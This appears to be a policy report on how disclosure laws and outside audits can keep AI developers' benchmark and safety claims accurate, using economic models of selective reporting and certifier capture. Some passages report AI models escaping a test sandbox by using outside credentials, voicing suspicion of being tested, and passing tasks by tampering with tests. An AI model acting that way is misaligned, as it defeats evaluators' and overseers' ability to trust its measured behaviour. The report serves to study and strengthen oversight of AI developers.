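# Mandatory Disclosure and Independent Assessment of AI Developers' Capability and Safety Claims

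## What AI developers claim and two ways of keeping the claims accurate

Companies that build large AI models publish statements about them with every major release. Most appear in a system card (also called a model card), the developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Others appear in launch announcements, separate risk reports, and the developer's frontier AI framework, its published rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Customers, investors and governments read these documents, but few of them can repeat the work behind them. The developer designed most of the tests, ran them, chose which results to publish, and has a financial interest in how the results look. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its November 2026 stock-market listing, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.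 Less than two weeks before the listing, the company had released new models with new test scores.

A government worried about flattering claims has two main tools. It can require developers to publish detailed information, or it can require or encourage checks by people who do not work for the developer. Which works better depends on the type of claim and how it might be wrong.

### Three kinds of claim

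A capability claim states what a model can do, usually as a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, against 56.3% for its predecessor and 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Someone with the tasks, the model and enough computing power could check a score by running the test again.

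Safety claims are harder to state precisely, and some say that a model's risk is low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low for Fable 5.2 and its sibling Mythos 5.2. The rating has measurements behind it. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Rating the risk as low still requires a judgement about how the models will behave outside the laboratory. Anthropic also reported that the new models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model,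 which makes their conduct outside tests harder to predict.

The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering earlier models, shows how judgements differ from counts. The report's argument about misalignment (a model pursuing ends its developer did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company's own list of threats is sufficient. Several are qualified as "somewhat likely" or "somewhat unlikely". No single experiment could confirm the conclusion, and a reader who rejects one claim has reason to doubt the whole argument.

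Other safety claims state that the developer followed its own rules. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), written with Beatrice Nolan for *Fortune*, describes a dispute over one such claim. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under which it would assess each new model in four categories of risk and assign it a tier from one to three in each. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, pointed out that the system cards for the company's next major releases, including GPT-6 Astra, contained no tiers. OpenAI answered that it was "confident" it complied with the law, and that an older document, its Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its approach. The watchdog replied that the older document has no assessment for loss of control, one of the four promised categories. Settling this kind of dispute requires examining what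 the company promised, what it did, and what records it kept, but not testing a model.

### Why the incentive points both ways

A developer benefits when its model's useful abilities look strong and its dangerous ones look weak. But the same ability can be both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that finds security flaws is very valuable both to people who defend software and to people who attack it.

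OpenAI's handling of Astra shows both pressures. NDTV Profit's *New AI Models, Critical Threshold, And A Design Debate* reports that the company announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached the "Critical" tier for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which ties levels of dangerous capability to the controls a model must have. Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build protections, and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to vetted users. But the rating also promoted the model, since no earlier model had reached that tier, and it came with a perfect score on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws. An outsider therefore can't tell from the high rating alone whether OpenAI was being candid or exaggerating.

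The two pressures also favor opposite ways of distorting a test. To make a useful ability look strong, a developer gives the model good tools, plenty of time and several attempts. To make a dangerous ability look weak, it limits all three or tests only a version trained to refuse. A low score on such a test is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get the model to do.

Developers can make inaccurate safety claims without anyone lying. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict of interest inside the company, where safety teams face pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a release meets its date. Developers do sometimes publish against their interest. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic raised its own misalignment rating from "very low" in February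 2026 to "low" in August. The change is some evidence of good faith, but little evidence that "low" is the right rating.

### Five ways to inflate a claim

An inflated claim is one that is more favourable to the developer than its full evidence supports, whether through honest mistake or deceit. Inflation takes five forms, which can be illustrated with a hypothetical developer's claim that its model "solves 80% of a coding benchmark", based on 400 solved out of the 500 tasks it counted.

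The crudest kind of inaccurate claim is a *false figure*. A developer may report that its model solved 360 tasks when it did not, because somebody misreported the total or a faulty scoring program passed answers that do not work. To rule this out, a reader needs either the result for every task, the model's answers and the scoring code, or a new run on the same version of the model.

In *selective reporting*, the developer publishes a true figure picked from a larger set and leaves out the rest. Suppose a model solves 77% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of two percentage points between runs. The best of ten runs will then score about 80%. A developer might also run eight coding benchmarks and publish only the three that went well. The reader needs a complete list of the runs, model versions and benchmarks, preferably one that the developer fixed before the results came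 in.

*Favourable conditions* often include multiple attempts at each task. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on one attempt, and one success in *k* attempts counts as a pass, its chance of passing is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 33% of the time on a single attempt therefore reaches about 80% with four. This formula assumes that all tasks are equally hard and all attempts are independent; real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes the gain smaller. Readers therefore need to know the number of attempts, the tools, the time and computing budget, and whether rival models in the same chart had the same conditions. They also need to know about contamination, because if the training data contained the tasks or their solutions, the model may have recalled answers that it could not have worked out.

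*Omission* means leaving out some other fact that would change how a reader interprets the figure. For example, a developer might not disclose that it dropped 60 of the benchmark's 560 tasks because its test environment could not run them. Counting those tasks as failures would lower the score to 71%. It might also not disclose that it tested a different version from the one it sells, or that the model passed some tasks by tampering with the tests. Unlike selective reporting, omission does not require an unflattering result to exist, since the developer may never have done the work. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI is an example, because it concerns promised assessments that are absent from the system cards. Readers can spot such a gap only if they know what should be there, so a fixed list of required items helps a great deal.

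The last form, the *unsupported conclusion*, can occur even when the developer discloses everything above. The 80% score may be correct, typical, fairly obtained and fully documented, but the developer concludes from it that the model "does the work of a professional software engineer". To judge that conclusion, the reader needs to know how the benchmark's makers chose the tasks, how professionals score under the same conditions, and whether high scorers go on to do well at real work.

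All five apply to safety claims too, though not equally. The main risks seem to be favourable conditions and selective reporting for benchmark scores, omission for claims of rule-following, and unsupported conclusions for low-risk ratings. Brundage and colleagues observe that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test, or show whether its results generalise or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings.

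### Disclosure, assessment and the words for checking

Mandatory disclosure legally requires a developer to publish specified information about its models, tests and safety practices. California, New York and Illinois have laws of this kind. These laws make the developer disclose more and replace loose statements with ones that a regulator, a rival or a journalist can later hold against it. But the developer still writes the text and supplies the numbers.

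Independent assessment is evaluation or verification by a party that is not part of the developer and does not gain from a favourable result. A separate testing firm may still gain from a favourable result if it wants the developer to hire it again. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts worry about this because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

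Both approaches need specific claims to work on. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be judged using evidence and argument. "We ran this test on the released version and it succeeded in 3% of cases" meets that standard, while "We take safety seriously" does not. They also noted that a verifiable claim may still go unchecked, since academics often lack the computing resources that industry has.

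Evaluation, verification and audit are easy to confuse, and the differences between them affect what a law achieves. Evaluation means measuring or characterising a property of a model, system or organisation. A laboratory that gives the model its own coding tasks is evaluating it. Verification means finding out whether a specific claim is true, in this case whether the model solved 400 of 500 tasks under the stated conditions. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment by a qualified party that ends in a stated conclusion about claims or compliance. It may include both evaluation and verification.

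A compliance audit checks whether a developer met stated requirements, which may not include making accurate claims about its model. If OpenAI had published a tier for loss of control, an auditor could have confirmed that it was published without checking whether it was correct. A law that requires "an audit" can therefore leave inflated claims uncorrected, depending on what the auditor must check.

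### Who can see what

What an outsider can check depends on access, which comes in roughly four levels.

| Access | What an outsider can examine | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | System cards, risk reports, regulatory filings, company papers | Whether the figures are true; tests that the developer did not mention |
| Public access to the model | The released model's behaviour on the outsider's own tests | Unreleased models, versions without safeguards, the developer's unpublished results |
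| Privileged access | Early versions or versions without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, unredacted reports | Anything the developer did not hand over |
| Internal records and staff | Test logs, computing records, records of decisions, interviews with employees | Categories that the developer excludes; skilful concealment |

Testers who use a model through public access need no more permission than an ordinary user does. The security company Gray Swan works largely on released models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, and the company says it publishes every result. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this makes its tests harder for others to repeat.

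Privileged access varies considerably between reviews. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received the unredacted report and other materials for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In October, for another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. They called their review relatively lightweight. A reviewer who has only the report can check whether its argument is coherent but has to trust the underlying measurements.

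NDTV describes an October 2026 arrangement in which Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees did not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

Outside evaluators who are given access may still not be free to publish what they find. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. The newer scheme has three tiers of outside evaluator. Those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. Those in the upper two do not, though Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, which the evaluators may criticise in public. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the four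 conditions that the company sets for an outside evaluator: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. These conditions are sensible, and an assessment can meet any three of them and still fail the fourth.

More access helps with some forms of inflation more than others. Anyone who can use the released model and obtain the benchmark can rerun the test behind the 80% claim, and may well discover that the figure is false or that the developer allowed a generous number of attempts. But rerunning the test won't reveal the five benchmarks that the developer tried and shelved. Finding those requires either access to the logs or a law that makes the developer list every test it ran and penalizes lying about the list.

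### What each approach adds

A government can use both disclosure and independent assessment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended both under the motto "trust but verify", with developers publishing information to clear standards and independent parties verifying their safety claims and risk assessments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a multi-author report from the Carnegie Endowment, interprets California's law in the same way, with companies trusted to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence while public bodies gain power to check it.

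Each approach also makes up for a weakness in the other. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues point out that verification has little value when a company makes only trivial claims, or none, and that disclosure rules can ensure there is something worth auditing. Auditors can examine material too sensitive to publish and confirm that the public version is accurate. They give the result as an assurance level, which grades how much they checked themselves and how much they took on the developer's word. The useful question is therefore how much a given kind of assessment adds to disclosure, and how much disclosure adds to that assessment.

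This report compares the two approaches by asking whether each would detect or deter each of the five forms of inflation. An approach detects inflation if someone outside the company ends up with evidence that the claim is inflated. It deters inflation if the developer holds back because it expects to lose more from exposure than it would gain from the inflation. An approach can do one without the other. A heavy penalty for false statements may deter a developer from publishing a false figure that no reader of a system card could have caught, because an employee might report it. An outside tester may show that a score is ten points too high, but if customers have already bought the product and no regulator acts, the developer has little reason to behave differently at the next release.

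## What economic theory predicts about disclosure and outside certification

When sellers know how good a product is and buyers can't find out, buyers pay one price for everything, and sellers of good products can't stand out. But Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that a seller who can prove its product's quality will reveal nearly everything it knows, even if no law requires it to. Grossman assumed that lying was already banned and found that a duty to disclose would add nothing when disclosure is free. This result holds only in part for AI developers, so disclosure rules and outside checks could help where punishing false statements is not enough.

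### Why silence gives a seller away

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across sellers. Each seller knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost or say nothing, but cannot lie. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

If every seller is silent, buyers pay 50, the average quality. A seller at 80 loses 30 by staying silent, so it proves its quality, as does every other seller above 50. The remaining silent sellers range from 0 to 50, so buyers pay them 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 then gain by proving their quality, which lowers the price paid to silent sellers to 12.5. After seven rounds, only sellers below about 0.8 are still silent. Economists call this process unravelling. It continues as long as the silent sellers differ in quality, because the best of them is always above the group's average and gains by disclosing.

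The argument holds even when there is only one seller. Grossman's example is a monopolist who sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the label promises "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. The seller gains nothing by making a vague but true claim, since buyers assume the lowest quality consistent with it.

In Milgrom's model, a seller has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the seller does best by reporting everything. Milgrom pointed out that this requires a lot of the buyer, who must be able to verify each reported item and also the statement "I have reported everything I know".

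### How well the premises fit AI developers

Unravelling depends on five premises, and AI developers satisfy some of them better than others.

1. Buyers can check the seller's statements at no cost. Grossman's examples are the weight of a diamond and the number of oranges in a box. His counterexample is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because it isn't specific enough. A benchmark score resembles the diamond's weight, although rerunning the test takes money and access to the model. A rating of misalignment risk as "low" is closer to the doctor's boast.

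2. Disclosure costs the seller nothing. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, works through what happens if it costs an amount *c*. A seller then speaks only if its quality exceeds the price of silence by at least *c*. With quality running evenly from 0 to 100, the threshold *T* satisfies *T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. A cost of 10 silences everyone below 20. AI developers face real costs of this kind, since a detailed account of a dangerous ability could help attackers, and details of a test could help rivals. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, used the distinction between commercially sensitive information and other information to explain why managers disclose selectively.

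3. Everyone in the audience agrees on what good news is. A high score for finding security flaws attracts customers and worries regulators. Smith cites a model by Wagenhofer in which good news can also provoke an outsider to act against the firm, and in some outcomes the firm discloses only middling values.

4. Buyers notice what is missing and think the worst of it. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, modelled a monopolist facing some buyers who know that a product might have adverse effects and others who have never thought of it. The larger the unaware group, the less likely the firm is to disclose. Specialists may notice that a system card lacks a well-known benchmark. Most customers won't, and nobody outside the company can notice the absence of a test that it invented for its own use.

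5. The seller knows its quality, and buyers know that it knows. Developers often have not run the relevant test, and outsiders often can't tell whether they have.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, similarly draw on research on other markets to note that unravelling is often incomplete because sellers bury or delay bad news, or make products hard to compare. They add that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks while saying little about limitations. Laboratory tests, covered in the next section, find incomplete unravelling even in very simple games.

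Sellers can also be more candid than the theory predicts. Smith cites Bertomeu and colleagues, who found that models of voluntary disclosure cannot explain how often company managers forecast bad news. Managers may want a reputation for openness, or fear lawsuits if they stay quiet. Similar motives could explain why Anthropic raised its own misalignment rating in August 2026.

Grossman thought a duty to disclose was useful in one case, when product quality is so vague that a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask". Most readers of a system card are in that position. But he also warned that under a broad duty, sellers who fear being sued for leaving something out will publish enormous amounts, some of it irrelevant, and buyers may no longer be able to tell good sellers from bad. A fixed list of required items avoids much of this problem, because the developer knows when it has published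 enough.

He also described warranties as a substitute for disclosure. If buyers can't verify quality but can observe a breakdown, the seller can offer a warranty against it, and buyers will be suspicious of any seller who offers less than full cover. This could work for some capability claims. A developer could, for instance, refund customers when its model fails at their coding tasks. Warranties are much less useful for claims about catastrophic risk, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

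### When the seller may have no evidence

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why managers withhold news that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. In the best-known version of the answer, which Smith's lecture sets out, some managers have nothing to report and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can hide among them. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this answer further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

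Let quality run evenly from 0 to 1, and let each seller have a 50% chance of holding evidence about its own quality. Sellers with evidence stay silent if their quality is below some threshold *T*. The silent group then contains two kinds of seller:

- sellers without evidence, who make up 0.5 of all sellers and have an average quality of 0.5;
- sellers hiding bad evidence, who make up 0.5*T* of all sellers and have an average quality of *T*/2.

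Buyers pay a silent seller the average for the whole group. A seller exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so that average must equal *T*:

*T* = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5*T* × *T*/2) / (0.5 + 0.5*T*)

This simplifies to *T*² + 2*T* − 1 = 0, which gives *T* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Every seller whose evidence shows a quality below 0.41 withholds it.

About 71% of sellers in this market are silent, and 29% of the silent sellers are hiding bad news. Buyers can't tell which ones, so all silent sellers get the same price of 0.41, which is the average value of their products. Sellers hiding bad news gain, since their products are worth only 0.21 on average. Sellers with no evidence lose, since theirs are worth 0.5 on average.

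The threshold *T*, below which sellers with evidence stay silent, falls slowly as evidence becomes more common. If *p* is the chance that a seller has no evidence, the same calculation gives *T* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*). When 90% of sellers have evidence, the threshold is 0.24. At 99%, it is 0.09.

Jung and Kwon suggest that investors can infer that managers had been withholding information when bad news arrives from an independent source and the managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared. An AI developer would reveal its withholding in the same way if it responded to an outsider's poor test result by publishing a better one that it had held for months.

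#### What a duty to report changes

A law could require developers to publish the result of every dangerous-capability test they run, without requiring them to run any. If all developers obey, buyers know that a silent developer has not tested. They stop suspecting it of hiding a bad result and pay it the average of 0.5. A developer that fears a bad result can therefore get that price by never testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) write in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". Under a voluntary rule, a developer tests because buyers would otherwise suspect it of having tested and hidden the result.

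The case for mandatory disclosure depends on what sellers know before they test. Shavell (1994) concludes in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* that voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on acquiring information, and that mandatory disclosure is better for society when the seller acquires it. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020) replied in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal result if owners know more than buyers before they investigate. AI developers usually do, because they watch a model throughout training and use it internally before they decide which formal tests to run.

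A duty to test as well as to report would fix this by making silence a violation, but only if someone can tell whether the developer ran the test. A developer could run a required test, get a bad result, and tell the regulator that the test environment broke down before producing a valid score. Without access to records, the regulator, like Dye's buyers, could not distinguish a missing result from a hidden one. The excuse loses credibility only slowly as genuine technical failures become rarer, so a few in the industry are enough to make it believable. Computing logs or interviews with the staff who ran the test would usually settle the matter. If developers also filed a list of planned tests in advance, the regulator would at least know which tests to ask about.

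### Ten runs and one published score

A developer can inflate a benchmark score through selective reporting, even if everything it reports is true. Suppose a model's true score, its average over many runs, is 70, and individual runs are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 3. The developer runs the benchmark ten times and publishes the best result. The highest of ten scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected published score is 70 + 1.54 × 3, or about 74.6.

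| Runs | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 71.7 |
| 5 | 73.5 |
| 10 | 74.6 |
| 20 | 75.6 |
| 100 | 77.5 |

The developer can truthfully write that its model scored 74.6 on the benchmark. A rival that publishes a single run of a model with a true score of 73 will look worse about two times in three. Averaging the same ten runs would have given a very good estimate, typically within about one point of the developer's true score of 70.

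Milgrom analysed a similar problem in one version of his model, where the buyer can take in only *k* pieces of data out of a larger number and the seller reports the *k* most favourable. The buyer expects this and discounts accordingly. Readers who knew that a benchmark score was the best of ten runs could likewise subtract 4.6 points. If they don't know the number of runs, they have to guess. They will overrate a developer that made ten runs if they assume it made one, and underrate a developer that made one if they assume it made ten. The underrated developer then has a reason to start picking its best run too. Milgrom suggested that others study sellers whose total number of data points nobody can verify.

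Requiring developers to state the number of runs would therefore remove most of this distortion, provided they state it truthfully. Requiring them to publish the average would be simpler for readers. Outside testers can estimate the true score from a few runs of their own, without knowing how many the developer made.

### When inflating a claim pays

A developer that cares only about money will inflate a claim when

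*gain* > *chance of detection* × *penalty*.

A developer can gain sales, investment or lighter regulation from an inflated claim, but if caught it faces a penalty in fines, damages and lost trust. If an inflated score is worth $20 million and the chance of detection is 5%, only a penalty above $400 million will deter the developer. If better testing raises the chance to 50%, a penalty above $40 million is enough.

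Disclosure and independent assessment change different terms.

| | Mandatory disclosure | Independent assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Falls if readers use the extra details to discount the claim | Falls if the result comes out before people rely on the claim |
| Chance of detection | Rises somewhat, since outsiders learn what to repeat and staff know what the company has sworn to | Rises most, if the assessor has enough access |
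| Penalty | Rises if the law punishes false or missing entries | Little change beyond bad publicity |

Deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so raising one does little while the other is close to zero. Under a plain ban on lying, the developer that publishes its best-of-ten score of 74.6 has broken no rule, so even certain detection would bring it only some embarrassment. If the law also requires the number of runs, the developer must either reveal that there were ten or report a false number, which a regulator can punish. But outsiders can't easily disprove a claim of "one run", so the new rule deters little unless someone may inspect the logs. Mandatory disclosure and independent assessment depend on each other most when the inflation comes from selective reporting.

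Unsupported conclusions are harder to deter by either route. A developer that concludes "low risk" from weak evidence has usually expressed an opinion, and courts rarely punish developers for poorly reasoned opinions. An assessor who disagrees in public can reduce what the developer gains from the claim, but only among people who trust the assessor more than the developer.

*Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) studies firms that test each other's products in the hope of getting a violator's product blocked from sale. It finds that testing by a regulator crowds out this private testing and can leave firms making less effort to comply. It also finds that relying on competitors works in industries with a moderate number of firms that have strong brands and high quality, a description that fits the leading AI developers fairly well. But a rival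 can test only the model on sale, and it gains less from correcting a score than from having a product banned. Competitor testing is therefore a plausible check on benchmark scores but a poor one on most safety claims.

The other warning is that penalties for silence can reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the probability of being caught, made the seller disclose less often. A likely reason is that buyers will pay more for a silent seller's asset if it comes with a chance of compensation, which makes silence more profitable. A fine that goes to the state gives buyers no compensation, so on this reasoning it is the safer design.

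### What can go wrong with a certifier

The obvious response to these problems is to have a third party check the claims. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces this practice in the United States to the 19th century. The predecessor of Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical devices for a fee in 1894, which gave makers of safe products a way to prove their products were safe. The paper also treats it as an open question whether certifiers have an incentive to be truthful and thorough, and theorists have found several reasons why they may not.

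An honest certifier can still tell buyers almost nothing. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a single certifier that sets its own fee and decides in advance how much of each result to publish. If quality again runs from 0 to 100, the certifier charges just under 50 and publishes only the names of the sellers who came to it. Buyers assume that any product without a certificate is worth 0, so even the worst seller pays the fee. Since every seller then has a certificate, buyers learn nothing from it and value each product at the average of 50, nearly all of which goes to the certifier. A statement that "independent experts reviewed this model", with no findings attached, would be a certificate of this kind.

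The choice of test creates a similar problem. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information a test provides, and that a planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard. Gill and Sgroi (2011), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, let the firm choose how tough its tester is. Passing a tough test raises buyers' opinion of the product a lot, while failing a lenient one is very damaging. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, products that pass a test have an average quality of 60 when the pass mark is 20 and 90 when it is 80. A reader who learns only that a model "passed external testing" can't tell how high the pass mark was, which is a reason to require that it be published with the result.

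Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Later work on credit ratings is less encouraging about competition, because more raters give the seller more opinions to choose from. In Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), each agency gives an honest, unbiased estimate, but the seller publishes only the best of several, and investors fail to correct for the selection. The best of several benchmark runs is inflated in the same way. If three honest assessors give estimates around a true value of 70 with a standard deviation of 3, the highest averages about 72.5. It averages only 70.4 for a simple product on which they nearly agree, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 75 when the standard deviation is 6.

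Competent assessors should nearly agree on an AI model's benchmark score but may disagree widely about its risk of misalignment. Developers therefore have the most scope to shop for a favorable assessor on the safety claims that most need a second opinion. A developer can do this without suppressing a finished report, by talking to several evaluators early on and giving access to the one who seems most sympathetic.

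Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, dropped the assumption that raters are honest. In their model, raters are paid by the companies they rate, and they weigh the fee for a flattering rating against the harm to their reputation if it proves wrong. Raters are more likely to inflate ratings when many investors take them at face value, and in boom times, when a wrong rating is less likely to come to light. Competition between raters can make the problem worse by making it easier for companies to shop for a favorable rating. The paper proposes that companies pay before they learn the rating, so that the rater can't sell a good result, and that every rating be published, so that companies can't hide a bad one. The later section on other industries covers how well bond ratings fit these predictions.

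An AI evaluator that takes no fee may still depend on the developer for access to unreleased models, which is valuable to a research organisation and which the developer can withdraw. The deterrence condition therefore applies to assessors too. An assessor that expects to lose access after a harsh report needs an opposing incentive, such as a real chance that a back-check (a second, independent measurement) will expose an overly lenient report. Having someone other than the developer choose the assessor would go further, because the developer could no longer shop for a lenient assessor or threaten to withdraw access from a harsh one.

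### A simulated market for AI evaluation

These models isolate one problem at a time, but a simulation published in October 2026 combines several. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. In some runs, large language models play the companies, the regulator and the funders, while in others all decisions follow fixed rules. Each company has true abilities in six areas, such as coding and safety, which no participant can see. The main measure is the gap between a company's published benchmark score and how well its model serves the customers whose needs best match that benchmark.

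The main experiment by Dave and colleagues tested private questions, a standard defence against companies that train for the test. In the runs with language models, making all the benchmarks private shrank the gap on 10 of 13 and widened it on the other three. The effect depended on what the hidden questions rewarded. In the simulation, the private version of a medical benchmark gave less credit for knowledge and more for reasoning, where the companies were already strong, so scores rose although the models had become no more useful to doctors. The researchers chose those shifts in credit themselves and did not test whether any real benchmark behaves this way. The result is still a reason to check what a private benchmark measures before trusting it more than a public one.

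In a smaller experiment on evaluator capture (an evaluator's dependence on revenue from the companies it evaluates), companies could pay to submit up to ten attempts per round and count only the best. Companies that paid also got early information about how new benchmarks would award credit. The real precedent for the multiple attempts is Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before it released Llama 4.

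In the only two pairs of runs where language models made the decisions, the gap between scores and usefulness widened by 0.011 and 0.008. One company gained about eight percentage points of market share on average, while the share of its budget going to safety fell by about two points. The direction of some effects is uncertain, because market concentration fell in these two comparisons but rose across 30 runs under fixed rules, and neither change was statistically reliable.

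The wider gap is also weak support for the theory of captured raters, because the experimenters built the cause into the simulation. If companies can submit ten attempts and publish the best, scores will rise faster than ability, as the best-of-ten calculation shows. A simulation like this is more useful for finding side effects that nobody assumed, such as the three benchmarks that got worse when they went private. Dave and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses and say it does not predict any real market. They also outline how to add a transparency mandate, and audits with penalties for broken safety commitments, but have not simulated either.

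## Controlled experiments on disclosure and on auditors' incentives

A seller can hide bad information by staying silent unless buyers assume the worst about whatever the seller leaves out. Economists can use laboratory experiments to test whether buyers do this, because the experimenter knows exactly what each seller is hiding. Economists have also tested a remedy for auditors' dependence on the companies they audit, in a two-year experiment with factories in India. None of these experiments involved an AI developer, so how far their results apply to AI depends on how similar the incentives and measurements are.

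### Readers are too relaxed about silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in pairs. One player, the sender, learns a secret number and either reveals it or stays silent. The other, the receiver, then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for closer guesses, and senders earn more for higher ones. If receivers were suspicious enough of silence, senders would reveal every number except the lowest.

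Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. They predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and they withheld more when they expected to gain more from silence. Many receivers did not realise how strongly silence suggested an unfavourable number. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a later paper, describes this mistake as partly ignoring the link between what a sender knows and whether the sender discloses it.

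Receivers made this mistake when they got no repeated feedback. When players learned the true number after every round, their behaviour moved towards the theoretical prediction. Buyers of AI rarely get such feedback. A customer who overlooks a missing benchmark in a system card is unlikely to find out later how the model would have scored. Independent testers could provide some of this feedback by publishing the missing scores. If that made readers more suspicious of omissions, developers would have a stronger reason to disclose voluntarily.

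### Hiding a bad result in a complicated report

A sender who is legally required to disclose information can still choose how to present it. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) used the same guessing game but made truthful reports compulsory. The secret number was from 1 to 10, and the sender chose how many numbers the report would contain, from 1 to 20. A computer then generated that many whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. A sender whose secret number was 2 could therefore report "2" or make the receiver add up 20 positive and negative numbers. The receiver had 60 seconds to read the report and guess the secret number.

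The main sessions had 294 participants, all aged 25 or under, who played 30 rounds each at a Harvard laboratory. They switched randomly between the two roles and learned the true number after every round. In theory, this game should unravel like the one with silence. Receivers should treat a long report as a sign of a low number, so senders with any number above 1 should keep their reports short.

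Less than half of the senders' reports contained five or fewer numbers. When the secret number was 1 or 2, most senders chose the maximum length of 20, and when it was 9 or 10, most sent the number by itself. The long reports led receivers to guess too high. When a report contained 16 to 20 numbers, receivers guessed 4.2 on average, while the secret number averaged 3.6. By the paper's calculation, senders with a 2 could expect to earn 71% more than they would have if receivers had seen through the tactic.

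Receivers had some understanding of why senders used long reports. At the end of the experiment, Jin and colleagues asked participants for the average secret number behind the longest reports. The average answer was 2.5, which was too low, and only 12.6% of participants answered too high. Yet the same people guessed 4.2 on average when they had a long report in front of them.

Overconfidence explains much of the gap. For example, a receiver who quickly adds up 20 numbers and gets 7 has probably made a mistake and should guess lower, because senders rarely hide a 7 in a long report. An overconfident receiver trusts their arithmetic and guesses 7 anyway. In a separate adding test, about a third of participants thought they had answered more questions correctly than they had. A statistical model that included only naive receivers did not reproduce the high guesses for middling numbers, but one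 that also included overconfidence did.

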